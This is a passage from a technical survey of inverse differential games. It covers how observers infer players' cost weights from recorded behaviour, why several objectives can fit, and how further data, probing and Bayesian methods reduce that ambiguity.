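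The researchers checked the result numerically by drawing 1,000 weight vectors from each player's solution set, excluding the true vector, and pairing every draw for player 1 with every draw for player 2. All million pairs satisfied the equilibrium conditions to within about $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is rounding error. Any candidate for player 1 can be paired with any candidate for player 2 because the rules are known and each player responds only to the other's rule. Candidates cannot always be paired this way when only position data are available. In the pushing example, (1, 1) and (1/2, 2) fit the positions, but (1, 2) does not.

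The accuracy of a solution set depends on the model used to derive it. If an observer used the same gains but left out the noise, the plane for player 1 would be $Q_1 + 1.459\,R_{12} = 2.389\,R_{11}$. When $R_{11}$ is fixed, this plane is parallel to the correct one, so it does not contain the true weights.

The trade between the state and the partner's effort isn't special to this example. Martirosyan and Cao (2023), in *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games*, give it for any number of players. Keep player $i$'s own effort weights, change its weights on the others' effort from $R_{ij}$ to $R'_{ij}$, and set

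$$Q'_i = Q_i + \sum_{j\neq i} K_j^\top\,(R_{ij} - R'_{ij})\,K_j.$$

The new game has the same equilibrium rules. The formula works because player $j$'s effort is a function of the state once player $j$'s rule is fixed. In the two-move pushing example, a small difference remained because $r$ added weight to $x(2)$ but not to $x(3)$, and the observer knew that $Q_1$ was the same at both steps. An endless game has no last step, so the observer lacks that clue.

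Martirosyan and Cao's algorithm starts from the user's guess at all the weights, adjusts the value matrices until the gains match, and then computes the state weights. It never changes the effort weights, so a user who started from different effort weights would get different state weights and an equally perfect fit.

The dynamics can enlarge the solution set further. From the condition $R_{ii}K_i = B_i^\top P_i F$, the observer learns only $B_i^\top P_i$, not $P_i$. Unless player $i$ acts directly on every state variable, many value matrices produce the same rule, which is why the strategies-first method couldn't identify drivers' true costs.

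### Behaviour that no cost explains

A solution set can also be empty. Huang, Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, asked when a given set of stable linear rules is a feedback equilibrium for at least one choice of quadratic costs. They wanted a test that uses only the rules and the dynamics, without a numerical search for the costs.

A continuous-time version of the cart shows the idea. Suppose players 1 and 2 push the cart towards the mark at rates $k_1$ and $k_2$ times its distance, so that the distance shrinks at the rate $k_1 + k_2$. With an effort weight of 1, player 1's rule is its best response for exactly one position weight,

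$$Q_1 = (k_1 + k_2)^2 - k_2^2.$$

If both rates are 1, then $Q_1 = 3$. If instead $k_2 = 1$ and $k_1 = -\tfrac12$, player 1 pushes the cart away while player 2 brings it back. The cart still reaches the mark, but $Q_1 = -\tfrac34$, so player 1 would have to want the cart off the mark. Adding a positive weight on player 2's effort to player 1's cost makes the required $Q_1$ more negative, so no costs with non-negative weights explain player 1's behaviour.

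For larger systems, the test compares each player's situation with and without its own feedback at every frequency of disturbance. This applies Kalman's 1964 condition to one player at a time, treating the other players' rules as part of the system. Huang and colleagues add a rank condition for each player, and together the conditions are necessary and sufficient. Failing the test shows that the players are not at a feedback equilibrium for any costs in the class, while passing it shows only that some costs would fit.

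Huang and colleagues also prove that the costs that explain the rules form a convex set, so any average of two such costs explains the rules too. This depends heavily on the data. In the example with the swapped players, where only the cart's positions were used, the solution set was two separate points, and their average did not explain the positions.

Their paper studies the problem from the perspective of a leader who chooses the costs to make selfish players behave in a desired way. The leader never has to penalise one player for another's actions, because a penalty on the shared state can always produce the same behaviour. An observer therefore can't tell which of the two penalties the players face.

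### Nonlinear games

Karg, Varga and Hohmann (2024), in *Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games*, carry the construction over to nonlinear dynamics. The observer first fits each player's rule, written $\mu_i(x)$, to the recordings. In continuous time, the equilibrium condition that replaces the Riccati equation is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*,

$$0 = \nabla V_i(x)^\top\,\dot{x} + q_i(x) + \sum_j \mu_j(x)^\top R_{ij}\,\mu_j(x),$$

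where $\dot{x}$ is the velocity of the state under everybody's rules and $q_i$ is player $i$'s cost for being in state $x$. It means that the cost a player still has to pay falls at exactly the rate at which the player is paying. If $V_i$ and $q_i$ are weighted sums of known functions, the equation is linear in all the weights.

The equation has to hold at every state, so the observer can pick any state, including one the players never visited, and get another equation. The supply never runs out, yet the rank may stop growing after a few. Stack the equations as $M\theta = z$. All the exact solutions then have the form

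$$\theta = \theta_0 + (I - M^+M)\,w,$$

where $\theta_0$ is one solution, $M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$ and $w$ is any vector. Multiplying $w$ by $I - M^+M$ removes every part of it that would disturb an equation. What is left can be added to the weights freely. The costs are unique up to scale exactly when nothing left over touches the cost weights. It doesn't matter if some weights in the value function stay undetermined, because the observer isn't after those.

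Here too, player $i$'s rule depends only on how $V_i$ changes in the directions its own controls can move the state. If driver 1's value function includes a term that depends only on the other car's speed, that term does not affect driver 1's rule, though the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation may still determine it.

Karg and colleagues show that approximating the value function leaves a bounded error in the players' rules, provided that the cost terms are chosen to match. If the cost terms can't satisfy the equation, the computed behaviour can in general be arbitrarily far from the observed behaviour. They also give an online version that updates the weights while the players are still acting, and provably converges to a member of the solution set, though not necessarily the true one.

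### Feasible payoffs in discrete games

Similar questions come up when players choose from a short list of actions instead of steering a continuous state. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani et al., 2026) studies two players who repeat the same game, each choosing at random with fixed probabilities that together form a Nash equilibrium. Each player has a table of losses with one entry for every pair of actions. The observer sees only the actions and estimates the *feasible payoff set*, which contains every pair of loss tables for which the players' probabilities are an equilibrium.

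An all-zero table is always in the set, because a player who loses nothing either way has no reason to change. This is the discrete version of the all-zero weights that earlier methods had to exclude. Actions that players rarely use cause a harder problem.

Say player 2 always plays its first action, and player 1 always plays its second. Let $a_{11}$ and $a_{21}$ be player 1's losses from its first and second actions. The observer can conclude only that the second is no worse, so $a_{21} \le a_{11}$. But if player 1 uses its first action even once in a thousand rounds, it must be indifferent between the two, so $a_{21} = a_{11}$. The feasible set then shrinks from a region to a line. The table with $a_{11} = 1$ and $a_{21} = -1$ is in the region but far from the line.

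An observer can't easily tell which case applies. If the rare action has a probability of one in a thousand in each round, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 1,000 rounds, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 rounds. At one in a million, it takes about three million. The probability can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of rounds is always enough. Barbara and colleagues prove that the exact problem is unlearnable in general.

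Hard limits have a similar effect in continuous games. When player 1 couldn't push harder than 0.3, every $Q_1$ above about 0.64 produced the same push. The observer can infer only an inequality from a player at a limit, rather than the equation they would get if the player were free to adjust in both directions.

Barbara and colleagues describe two ways to make the problem learnable. If every action that a player uses has at least a known minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$, the number of rounds needed to estimate the set to accuracy $\epsilon$, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, is at least of the order of

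$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)} + \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions per player. The first part is the price of finding out which actions the players use at all, and the second is the price of measuring how often. The other way is to accept tables for which the play is only nearly an equilibrium, so that neither player could save more than a small amount $\alpha$ by switching. This softens the jump, but the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. In both cases the observer ends up with an accurate picture of the whole set and still doesn't know which table in it is the true one.

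Players who sometimes choose worse actions can reveal more than perfect ones. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, assume a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player picks better actions more often but not always. They study zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that player 1 picks action $a$, $\nu$ the list of player 2's probabilities, and $Q(a,\cdot)$ the row of payoffs for action $a$. Then

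$$\big(Q(a,\cdot) - Q(1,\cdot)\big)\,\nu = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)},$$

where $\eta$ measures how reliably the players choose well. With $\eta = 1$, a player who picks one action 73% of the time and another 27% must expect about one unit more from the first. At an exact Nash equilibrium, a player who mixes two actions expects the same from both, and how often it uses each reveals nothing about the size of its own payoffs. The gain depends on knowing $\eta$, since strong preferences and careful choices look alike.

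Even so, two players with $m$ and $n$ actions provide only $m + n - 2$ equations, so a game with five actions each has eight equations for 25 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore write the payoffs as a weighted sum of $d$ known features and prove that the weights are unique exactly when the stacked equations have rank $d$. With five actions each, the weights can be unique only if there are at most eight of them. When the rank is lower than $d$, they estimate a region of possible weights instead of a single point. More data shrink this region towards the true solution set, but never to a single point. The error falls like one over the square root of the number of rounds.

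### A case where the answer is unique

Consideration for others was impossible to separate from other motives in the two-player example. Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, describe a setting where an observer can separate them. It is a *mean-field game*, which models a population so large that each agent responds to the average instead of to particular others. An agent might be a fisher, whose state $X$ is the wealth it has drawn from a shared stock. It chooses an effort $a$ to minimise the expected total over time of

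$$\tfrac12\Big[c_a\,a^2 + c_x\,X^2 + c_\mu\big(\lambda\,\bar{m} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{X}\big)^2\Big].$$

The cost of labour is $c_a$. The agent takes the population average $\bar{m}$ as given but can change its own expected state $\bar{X}$. A regulator sets the charges $c_x$ and $c_\mu$ and would like to know $c_a$ and the altruism level $1 - \lambda$, which are private. An agent with $\lambda = 1$ is selfish, while one with $\lambda = 0$ acts as if everyone would do what it does.

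In equilibrium, effort is a straight-line function of the agent's state, $a = k(t)\,X + b(t)$. The slope $k(t)$ depends on the labour cost $c_a$ and not on altruism, so the regulator can infer $c_a$ from it. The intercept $b(t)$ is zero for a selfish agent, because that agent believes it can't influence the charge on the average. An altruistic agent adjusts its effort to bring the average down, and once $c_a$ is known, the size of the adjustment gives $\lambda$. Cao and colleagues prove that $c_a$ and $\lambda$ are unique if the agent's effort and its current state both raise its future state.

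The proof has an exception when the population average starts at zero. The average then stays at zero, the intercept is zero for everybody, and altruists look just like selfish agents. In this case, the denominator in the formula for $\lambda$ is zero.

The uniqueness also depends heavily on what the regulator knows beforehand. If $c_x$ were private too, the slope would give only the ratio $c_x/c_a$, and the intercept only $(1-\lambda)/c_a$ for a known $c_\mu$. These two values can't determine the three unknowns, so a fisher with high labour costs and strong altruism would behave like one with lower costs and weaker altruism. In the two-player example, the weight on the state was unknown, and that alone made it impossible to infer how much player 1 cared about its partner.

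### Why regularisation does not settle the question

When several objectives fit the observations, software still has to return an answer. The usual method is *regularisation*, which adds a small penalty to the misfit, most often on the sum of the squared weights. Li and colleagues suggest it for their counterexample and show that it reduces the number of best solutions. Liao and colleagues also suggest using the smallest weights that fit, to keep the estimate stable.

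In the pushing example, the squared weights sum to 2 for (1, 1) and to 4.25 for (1/2, 2), so the penalty selects (1, 1), which happens to be correct. If the true weights had been (1/2, 2), the cart would have moved in the same way, and the software would have received the same data and returned (1, 1) with the same confidence.

The choice also depends on the arbitrary units of each player's cost, even though changing them alters neither the players nor the data. Halving player 2's cost, so that its effort weight is 1, changes the candidates to (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1). Their squares have the same sum, so the penalty does not distinguish between them. Halving the cost again changes the candidates to (1, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and the penalty then selects the wrong pair.

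In open-loop play, a whole line of weights fits the cart's path. The smallest pair, (1.2, 0.6), reproduces the path perfectly but gives player 1 twice the weight of player 2, although the true weights are equal.

Other selection rules, such as choosing the candidate that makes the fewest extra assumptions about how the players randomise, have the same limitation. Each is reasonable if the observer has independent grounds for it, such as evidence that people in similar settings tend to have small weights, because it then adds information about the players. Without such grounds, it only makes the output repeatable. Barbara and colleagues prefer to estimate the whole set first and leave the selection to the user, who may know that the game is symmetric or may want a choice that is safe under every candidate.

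Selecting the wrong candidate does not harm predictions about the same players in the same situation, as long as they keep to the same equilibrium. They might not, because a candidate game may have other equilibria. When the situation changes, the candidates predict different behaviour. For example, if player 2 had to move the cart alone in a single push, it would cover a third of the distance with $Q_2 = 1$ and half of it with $Q_2 = 2$.

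## What further data would tell the candidate objectives apart?

When several sets of cost weights fit a recording, the observer can collect more recordings of the same interaction, record a different interaction, or measure something new. In the pushing example, the weights (1, 1) and (1/2, 2) produce exactly the same cart motion. The table shows what the observer would see under each pair in the single-move version of the game.

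| What the observer adds | With weights (1, 1) | With weights (1/2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Another round from the same start | Cart stops at 0.4 | Cart stops at 0.4 |
| A round that starts at 2 | Cart stops at 0.8 | Cart stops at 0.8 |
| A round in which player 2 pushes alone | Cart stops at 0.67 | Cart stops at 0.5 |
| A gear that doubles the effect of player 1's push | Cart stops at 0.18 | Cart stops at 0.25 |
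| A force gauge on player 1's handle | Push of −0.4 | Push of −0.2 |

Repeating the round only averages out sensor noise. Starting further away doesn't help either, because in a linear game all the pushes scale with the distance. The gear does help, because it changes the equilibrium so that the cart stops at $1/(1 + 4Q_1 + Q_2/2)$. The ordinary round gives $Q_1 + Q_2/2 = 1.5$, so the two rounds together determine both weights from the cart's positions alone.

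The force gauge is the most direct remedy when one is available. The observer can also ask the agents about their preferences. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) cites a long line of work in economics that infers preferences from questions, such as whether an outcome is worth at least a given amount. In traffic, camera images may show signs of a driver's intent before the car's motion does.

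### What more of the same data buys

In their 2025 paper on games whose costs change over time, Ren and Kamgarpour work out how quickly extra recordings reduce the error. A driver may care mostly about collisions in the middle of a junction and mostly about the destination afterwards, so every time step gets its own weights. Each player follows a rule

$$u_i(t) = -K_i(t)\,x(t) - \alpha_i(t),$$

where the constant $\alpha_i(t)$ lets the player aim for somewhere other than zero. As in the endless game, exactly known rules give a linear system for the weights, but now there is one for each step, $M_i(t)\,\theta_i(t) = 0$, where $\theta_i(t)$ lists the weights followed by a 1. The numbers in $M_i(t)$ depend on the weights at later steps, so the method starts at the last step and works backwards.

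Suppose player 1's weight on the cart's position could differ between $x(2)$ and $x(3)$. On the last move the gains are 0.4 and 0.2, which leaves 0.4 of the distance, so the weight on $x(3)$ is $0.4/0.4 = 1$. The first move gives a value weight of $0.449/0.340 = 1.32$. Subtracting the 0.32 that comes from the last move leaves a weight of 1 on $x(2)$. If the observer overestimates player 1's last gain by 10%, at 0.44, the weight on $x(3)$ comes out at $0.44/0.36 = 1.22$ and the weight on $x(2)$ at 0.97, so an error in one gain makes both weights wrong.

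The main result concerns rules that the observer has estimated from $n$ recordings, with exact states and noisy controls. To get each step's rule right to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the observer needs a number of recordings of the order of

$$n \sim \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The error in the weights at step $t$ is then at most proportional to $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $(1-\delta)^{T-t+1}$. Halving the error takes four times as many recordings. The guarantee is weakest for the earliest steps, because errors from all the later steps carry over to them. With 20 steps and $\delta$ at 1%, it holds for the first step with a probability of only 82%. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.1% raises that to 98% and takes at most 50% more recordings. The proof assumes that small errors in the rules don't change the rank of $M_i(t)$ or which weights are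 at their lower limit.

The error bound measures how far the estimate is from the weights that the method would return if it had the exact rules, and those weights may differ from the true ones. With three state variables and one control per player, each step gives four equations for 13 unknown entries. The method picks one solution with positive entries, and more recordings bring the estimate closer to that solution.

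Ren and Kamgarpour tried this on three simulated cars at a crossing. They solved the game again with the inferred weights and compared the result with the true behaviour.

| Data | Average error in state | Average error in control |
|---|---|---|
| 20 recordings | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 100 recordings | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Exact rules | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With five times the data, both errors fell about fivefold, compared with the factor of a little over two expected from the bound. However, two sample sizes are too few to establish a rate, and both errors measure only reproduction.

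### Excitation

How well a recording distinguishes the candidate objectives depends on which states the players visited. Control engineers say data have enough *excitation* if the system has moved through states varied enough for every unknown parameter to affect its behavior.

Suppose the readings of player 1's last push are off by about 0.01, and the observer fits a gain and a constant to two recordings. If the cart stood at 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other, the gain will be off by about 0.14. An overestimate of that size would give an estimate of 2.1 for $Q_1$ when its true value is 1. If the cart stood at 0 and 1, the same reading errors would put the gain off by about 0.014, and an overestimate would give 1.07 for $Q_1$. The sample-size formula that Ren and Kamgarpour use also depends on how much the states vary. The required number of recordings grows like $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$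 is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average squares and products of the state variables and a constant. Roughly, $\sigma$ measures the variation in whichever combination of state variables varies least. If $\sigma$ falls to a tenth of its value, the required number of recordings grows a hundredfold.

Excitation can also be missing altogether. Say that a driver's cost includes the term

$$w\,\max(0,\; 5 - d)^2,$$

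where $d$ is the gap to the next car in metres. If the gap never falls below five metres, the term is zero throughout and so are its derivatives. The weight $w$ drops out of the equilibrium conditions, and a reckless driver looks just like a careful one. A thousand hours of such traffic would not help. If the term fades out gradually instead of stopping at five metres, $w$ has some effect at any distance, but sensor noise soon hides it. The observer needs recordings in which the cars' preferred paths conflict.

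In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a matching result for a single agent. If the agent can't reach every state from where it starts, an observer can't identify its reward function, because its behaviour contains no information about the states it never visits. Random disturbances provide some excitation without any intervention by the observer, as they did for the cart. But small disturbances only move the agent to states near its usual path, and in ordinary traffic few of those states are near misses.

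### New partners and new surroundings

Once the observer knows every player's rule, more recordings of the same game will not shrink the solution set, no matter how varied the starting states are. Shrinking it requires changing something about the game while keeping the players' cost functions the same.

A new partner can be enough. Take the continuous-time cart again, where players 1 and 2 push at rates $k_1$ and $k_2$ times the distance. Player 1's effort weight is 1, and it may also put a weight $r$ on player 2's effort. Its rule is then a best response exactly when

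$$Q_1 + r\,k_2^2 = (k_1 + k_2)^2 - k_2^2.$$

A considerate player with $Q_1 = 2$ and $r = 1$ and a selfish player with $Q_1 = 3$ and $r = 0$ both push at rate 1 when their partner pushes at rate 1. With a partner who pushes at rate 2, the considerate player speeds up to 1.16 because its partner is working harder, while the selfish player slows to 0.65. The considerate player's rates with the two partners give the equations $Q_1 + r = 3$ and $Q_1 + 4r = 6$, whose only solution is $Q_1 = 2$, $r = 1$. The second partner could be a machine that pushes at a fixed rate, as long as player 1 knows the rate and minds the machine's effort as much as a person's, though this last condition seems doubtful for people.

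For one agent on its own, Cao and colleagues show exactly what a change of surroundings can reveal. Their agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with a known degree of randomness $\lambda$, and counts each later reward less by a discount factor $\gamma$. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathcal{T}(s'|s,a)$ the probability that it then lands in $s'$. For *any* function $v$ of the state, the behaviour is optimal for the reward

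$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s'|s,a)\, v(s'),$$

and $v$ is then the agent's value function. The observer can't tell whether an action is attractive for its own sake or for where it leads, and $v$ is the freedom this leaves. If there are ten states, ten numbers remain undetermined.

Suppose the observer also sees an agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or different dynamics. Mark everything in the second setting with a tilde. The two expressions for $f$ must agree, which gives

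$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\tilde\pi(a|s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s'|s,a)\,v(s') - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde{\mathcal{T}}(s'|s,a)\,\tilde v(s') - v(s) + \tilde v(s).$$

Each state-action pair gives one such equation, with only two unknowns per state. If the settings differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. In the one-dimensional linear-quadratic case, two different discount factors always suffice. If the settings are nearly alike, the equations are ill-conditioned, and small errors in the estimated behaviour cause large errors in the reward.

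Cao and colleagues tested this with ten states and five actions. The reward fitted to behaviour at a discount factor of 0.95 alone reproduced that behaviour almost perfectly but was wrong. When they added behaviour at a discount factor of 0.25, all six random starts of the search ended close to the true reward, with errors about ten times smaller. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same question for two and three experts.

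Amin and Singh let the observer choose the agent's environment. They separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the units of reward, from ambiguity due to a poor choice of experiment. An agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square $x$ may or may not also value square $y$. If the observer moves the walls so that $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, and the agent goes to $y$, then the agent places some value on $y$, and the observer can estimate roughly how much from the distances.

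An observer who can set the dynamics at will needs very few experiments. The observer first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time. The observer finds the worst state the same way. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the observer adjusts the odds by bisection until the agent is indifferent. The observer can do this for all the states at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1% of the range, the procedure takes about 21 experiments, because the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision.

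An experimenter who can only build walls has fewer options. In a 10-by-10 maze with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, the best of more than a thousand reward estimates from a single maze was still off by more than 5 on at least one square. Amin and Singh therefore choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible in the worst case. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible plan.

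### How much of this carries over to games

Both sets of results are for a single agent. The step that carries over best to several agents is combining the equations from different settings. In a feedback equilibrium, the other players' rules are part of each player's environment, so an observer who knows those rules has a separate one-player problem for each player. Each new setting adds another system $M_i\theta_i = 0$ in the same weights, and the rank condition applies to the stacked systems. For the two cars in the previous section, a general quadratic cost has 42 weights and each setting gives at most 16 independent equations, so determining the weights up to scale requires at least three settings.

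The guarantee from two settings does not carry over directly to games. It requires the agent's reward for each state and action to be the same in both settings. A weight on a partner's effort breaks this requirement because it acts like a penalty on the state, and the size of that penalty depends on the partner's rule. The other players also adapt to any change, so the observer has to learn everyone's rule again, and the group may settle into a different equilibrium. The gamble procedure carries over least well, because the agent's choice alone must determine the odds. In a game, the observer would have to script all the other players to ensure this.

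### Transfer as a test

Predicting behaviour under new dynamics is a stricter test than replaying the original recordings, because the inferred costs have to produce a new equilibrium. Replaying the recordings can't distinguish between members of a solution set, since all of them fit by definition. Cao and colleagues connect this to a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules may fail when a government uses it to predict the effects of a new policy.

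The 2026 paper by Ren and Kamgarpour makes the test precise by solving the game under the new dynamics twice, once with the true costs and once with the inferred ones, and scoring both results by each player's true cost. The difference between the scores has a bound proportional to the errors in the weights and the dynamics. This bound holds for any inferred costs that reproduce the original rules, even if they aren't the true ones. Both sets of costs give the same rules under the original dynamics, and a small change in the dynamics changes each set of rules only slightly, so the two sets stay close.

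A successful transfer to *similar* dynamics is therefore weak evidence that the costs are right. For example, if the partner's rate rises from 1 to 1.1, the considerate player pushes at 1.00 and the selfish player at 0.95, which an observer could easily confuse. Their pushes differ clearly only with the much stronger partner. The bound also doesn't cover games with hard limits, because the method's equations for a limit's multiplier may have several solutions.

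In a physical test, Ren and Kamgarpour used three small wheeled robots, each with its own destination. They chose costs, computed an equilibrium from them for the laboratory floor, and inferred costs from that equilibrium. They then used the inferred costs to drive the robots on four surfaces. For each surface, they measured how the wheels responded and gave the solver the corresponding dynamics. The cost difference is summed over the robots and averaged over ten runs.

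| Surface | Cost difference | Change in dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory floor | 0.77 | None |
| Paper | 2.46 | 0.195 |
| Fabric | 6.13 | 0.618 |
| Wet floor | 42.25 | 2.81 |

The difference between the real runs and the computed ideal paths grows almost exactly in proportion to the change in dynamics from the laboratory floor to paper and fabric. Some of this difference is ordinary driving error, as the 0.77 on the unchanged floor shows. On the wet floor the wheels slipped and the robots did not move. That failure is little evidence about the inferred costs, because the robots would have been stuck with the true costs too. The robots' "expert" behaviour came from a solver, so the experiment tested the reuse of costs, not their inference from observed motion.

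### Probing

An observer who takes part in the game can create informative situations instead of waiting for them. In *active probing*, the observer chooses its actions partly so that another player's response will reveal that player's objective. Sadigh and colleagues proposed this for autonomous cars in 2016. Much of the later work uses a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds.

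In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023) start with a short list of candidate objectives for the follower. The leader picks the controls for which the follower's predicted responses differ most across the candidates. In simulations with wheeled robots, these controls identified the right candidate faster than random controls did.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, handle a continuous range of objectives. Their follower picks action $u_F$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda J_F}$, so low-cost actions are more likely. The leader scores each of its own actions $u_L$ by the *Fisher information*,

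$$\mathcal{F}(u_L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(u_F \mid u_L, \theta)\right)^{2}\right],$$

which measures how sharply the likely responses depend on the unknown weight $\theta$. After $n$ rounds, the standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n\mathcal{F}}$.

In the one-move pushing example, suppose player 1 leads and tries to learn $Q_2$, with $\lambda = 10$ and both true weights equal to 1. The information is then $1.48\,(1 + u_1)^2 + 0.06$, where $1 + u_1$ is how far from the mark player 1 leaves the cart.

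| Player 1's push | Information per round | Rounds for a standard error of 0.1 | Player 1's cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.31 (best for itself) | 0.77 | 131 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.54 | 65 | 0.74 |
| +1 (away from the mark) | 5.98 | 17 | 1.91 |

Player 1 learns fastest by making things worse and watching how hard player 2 works to repair them. To balance learning against its own cost, the leader in the method of Chen and colleagues minimises

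$$\mathbb{E}[J_L] - \rho_t\,\mathcal{F}(u_L),$$

where $\rho_t$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. With $\rho_t = 0.15$, player 1 would not push at all, and as $\rho_t$ falls it returns to a push of −0.31. The estimates converge to the true weights, and for quadratic costs the leader's behaviour converges to what it would do if it had known them from the start.

These proofs assume identifiability, meaning that different weights lead to different responses whatever the leader does. They also assume that the leader knows $\lambda$. If the leader knew neither $\lambda$ nor player 2's effort weight, it could not use any probe to distinguish strong preferences from careful choices.

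A more serious worry is that a probe changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. The follower in this model responds to each push without considering why its partner would push the cart the wrong way. A follower who looked ahead would have a reason to mislead. If player 1 came to believe that $Q_2$ was zero, it would push by 0.5 in later rounds instead of 0.31, so player 2 would gain by appearing not to care. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found that probing beat passive learning in simulated driving, but its simulated human had a fixed way of responding. The paper suggests, as a next step, learning how people adapt.

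Real drivers may also fail to notice a probe. In the driving-simulator study *In the driver's mind* (2024), people decided whether to overtake while an automated car approached from the other direction. Even braking at 5 metres per second squared for two seconds, which slowed that car by 36 kilometres per hour, had no significant effect on which gaps people accepted or how quickly they decided. They may have been too far away to see the change, or the simulator's display may have been too coarse to show it. A probe has to be strong enough for the other driver to perceive, but a strong probe is more likely to be dangerous or to make that driver suspicious.

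## How can an observer represent the uncertainty that remains?

An observer often has to act while several objectives still fit the data. In Jain and colleagues' junction run, described earlier, the other car's early motion fitted both going straight on and turning left, and the robot crashed because it relied on the single maximum-likelihood goal. The robot needs to keep both goals, with a probability for each. Averaging them would be no better than choosing one, because the average is a place between them where the other driver does not want to go.

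### Bayes' rule for cost weights

Let $\theta$ stand for whatever is unknown about the players' objectives, such as cost weights or a destination, and $y$ for the measurements. The *prior* $p(\theta)$ is the probability that the observer gives to $\theta$ before seeing the measurements, and the *posterior* $p(\theta \mid y)$ is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}.$$

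The *likelihood* $p(y \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the measurements if $\theta$ is true. To compute it, the observer solves the game for $\theta$ and applies the observation model to the resulting path.

For two candidates, $p(y)$ cancels:

$$\frac{p(\theta_a \mid y)}{p(\theta_b \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid \theta_a)}{p(y \mid \theta_b)} \cdot \frac{p(\theta_a)}{p(\theta_b)}.$$

If both candidates predict the same measurements, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. In the pushing example with feedback play, the weights (1, 1) and (1/2, 2) produce the same cart motion. An observer who starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of (1, 1) will still have odds of 4 to 1 after a thousand recordings of the cart. Those odds come entirely from the prior, though a reader could mistake them for a finding.

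A force gauge on player 1's handle changes this. Suppose the gauge's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the gauge reads −0.40 on the first push, where the candidates predict −0.449 and −0.211. That reading is 5.3 times as probable under (1, 1) as under the other candidate, so odds of 4 to 1 in its favor become 21 to 1. An observer who had started at 1 to 4 would reach only 1.3 to 1 and would need more readings to be sure.

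By the same arithmetic, a driver's intention can become clear suddenly. If a sensor locates a car to within 20 centimetres and the predicted paths for "straight on" and "left" are 5 centimetres apart, ten readings typically move even odds to about 1.4 to 1. Once the paths are 50 centimetres apart, a single reading typically moves even odds to 23 to 1.

Maximum likelihood returns the peak of the posterior under a uniform prior, as Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*. Adding a penalty on squared weights returns the peak under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Both methods discard the rest of the distribution, including any second peak of nearly the same height.

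The full posterior is slow to compute because its denominator $p(y)$ adds up the likelihood over every possible $\theta$, and each value requires solving another game. With five unknown weights and 20 trial values for each, that is 3.2 million games, or nearly two hours at two milliseconds per game. The prior is usually unknown as well. Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior, and they differ in which distribution shapes they can represent and when they solve the games.

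### Particle filters

A *particle filter* replaces the full range of possibilities with a finite set of weighted guesses, called particles. At every time step, the observer solves a game for each particle to predict the next state. When a measurement arrives, the observer multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that measurement under that particle's prediction. The particles can represent any number of peaks, as long as at least one particle lies near each.

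Jain and colleagues trace the use of particle filters for inverse games to a 2020 master's thesis by Lasse Peters. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) give a robot everyone's costs and use a particle filter to infer which equilibrium the people around it are playing. When two people cross paths, either can go first, and both outcomes are equilibria. With three people, the researchers found eight different kinds of equilibrium. Each particle is one equilibrium, which they find by starting the game solver from a random set of plans. They say the same filter could also infer the players' cost parameters.

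The three-player game used 50 particles. Solving a game from scratch took 50 milliseconds, but updating the previous solution took just under 2 milliseconds, so all 50 updates fit into the planning interval of 0.1 seconds. The five-player game used 150 particles. Updating all of them took 19.7 seconds, but the average was 3.2 seconds because many particles represented the same equilibrium and could be merged.

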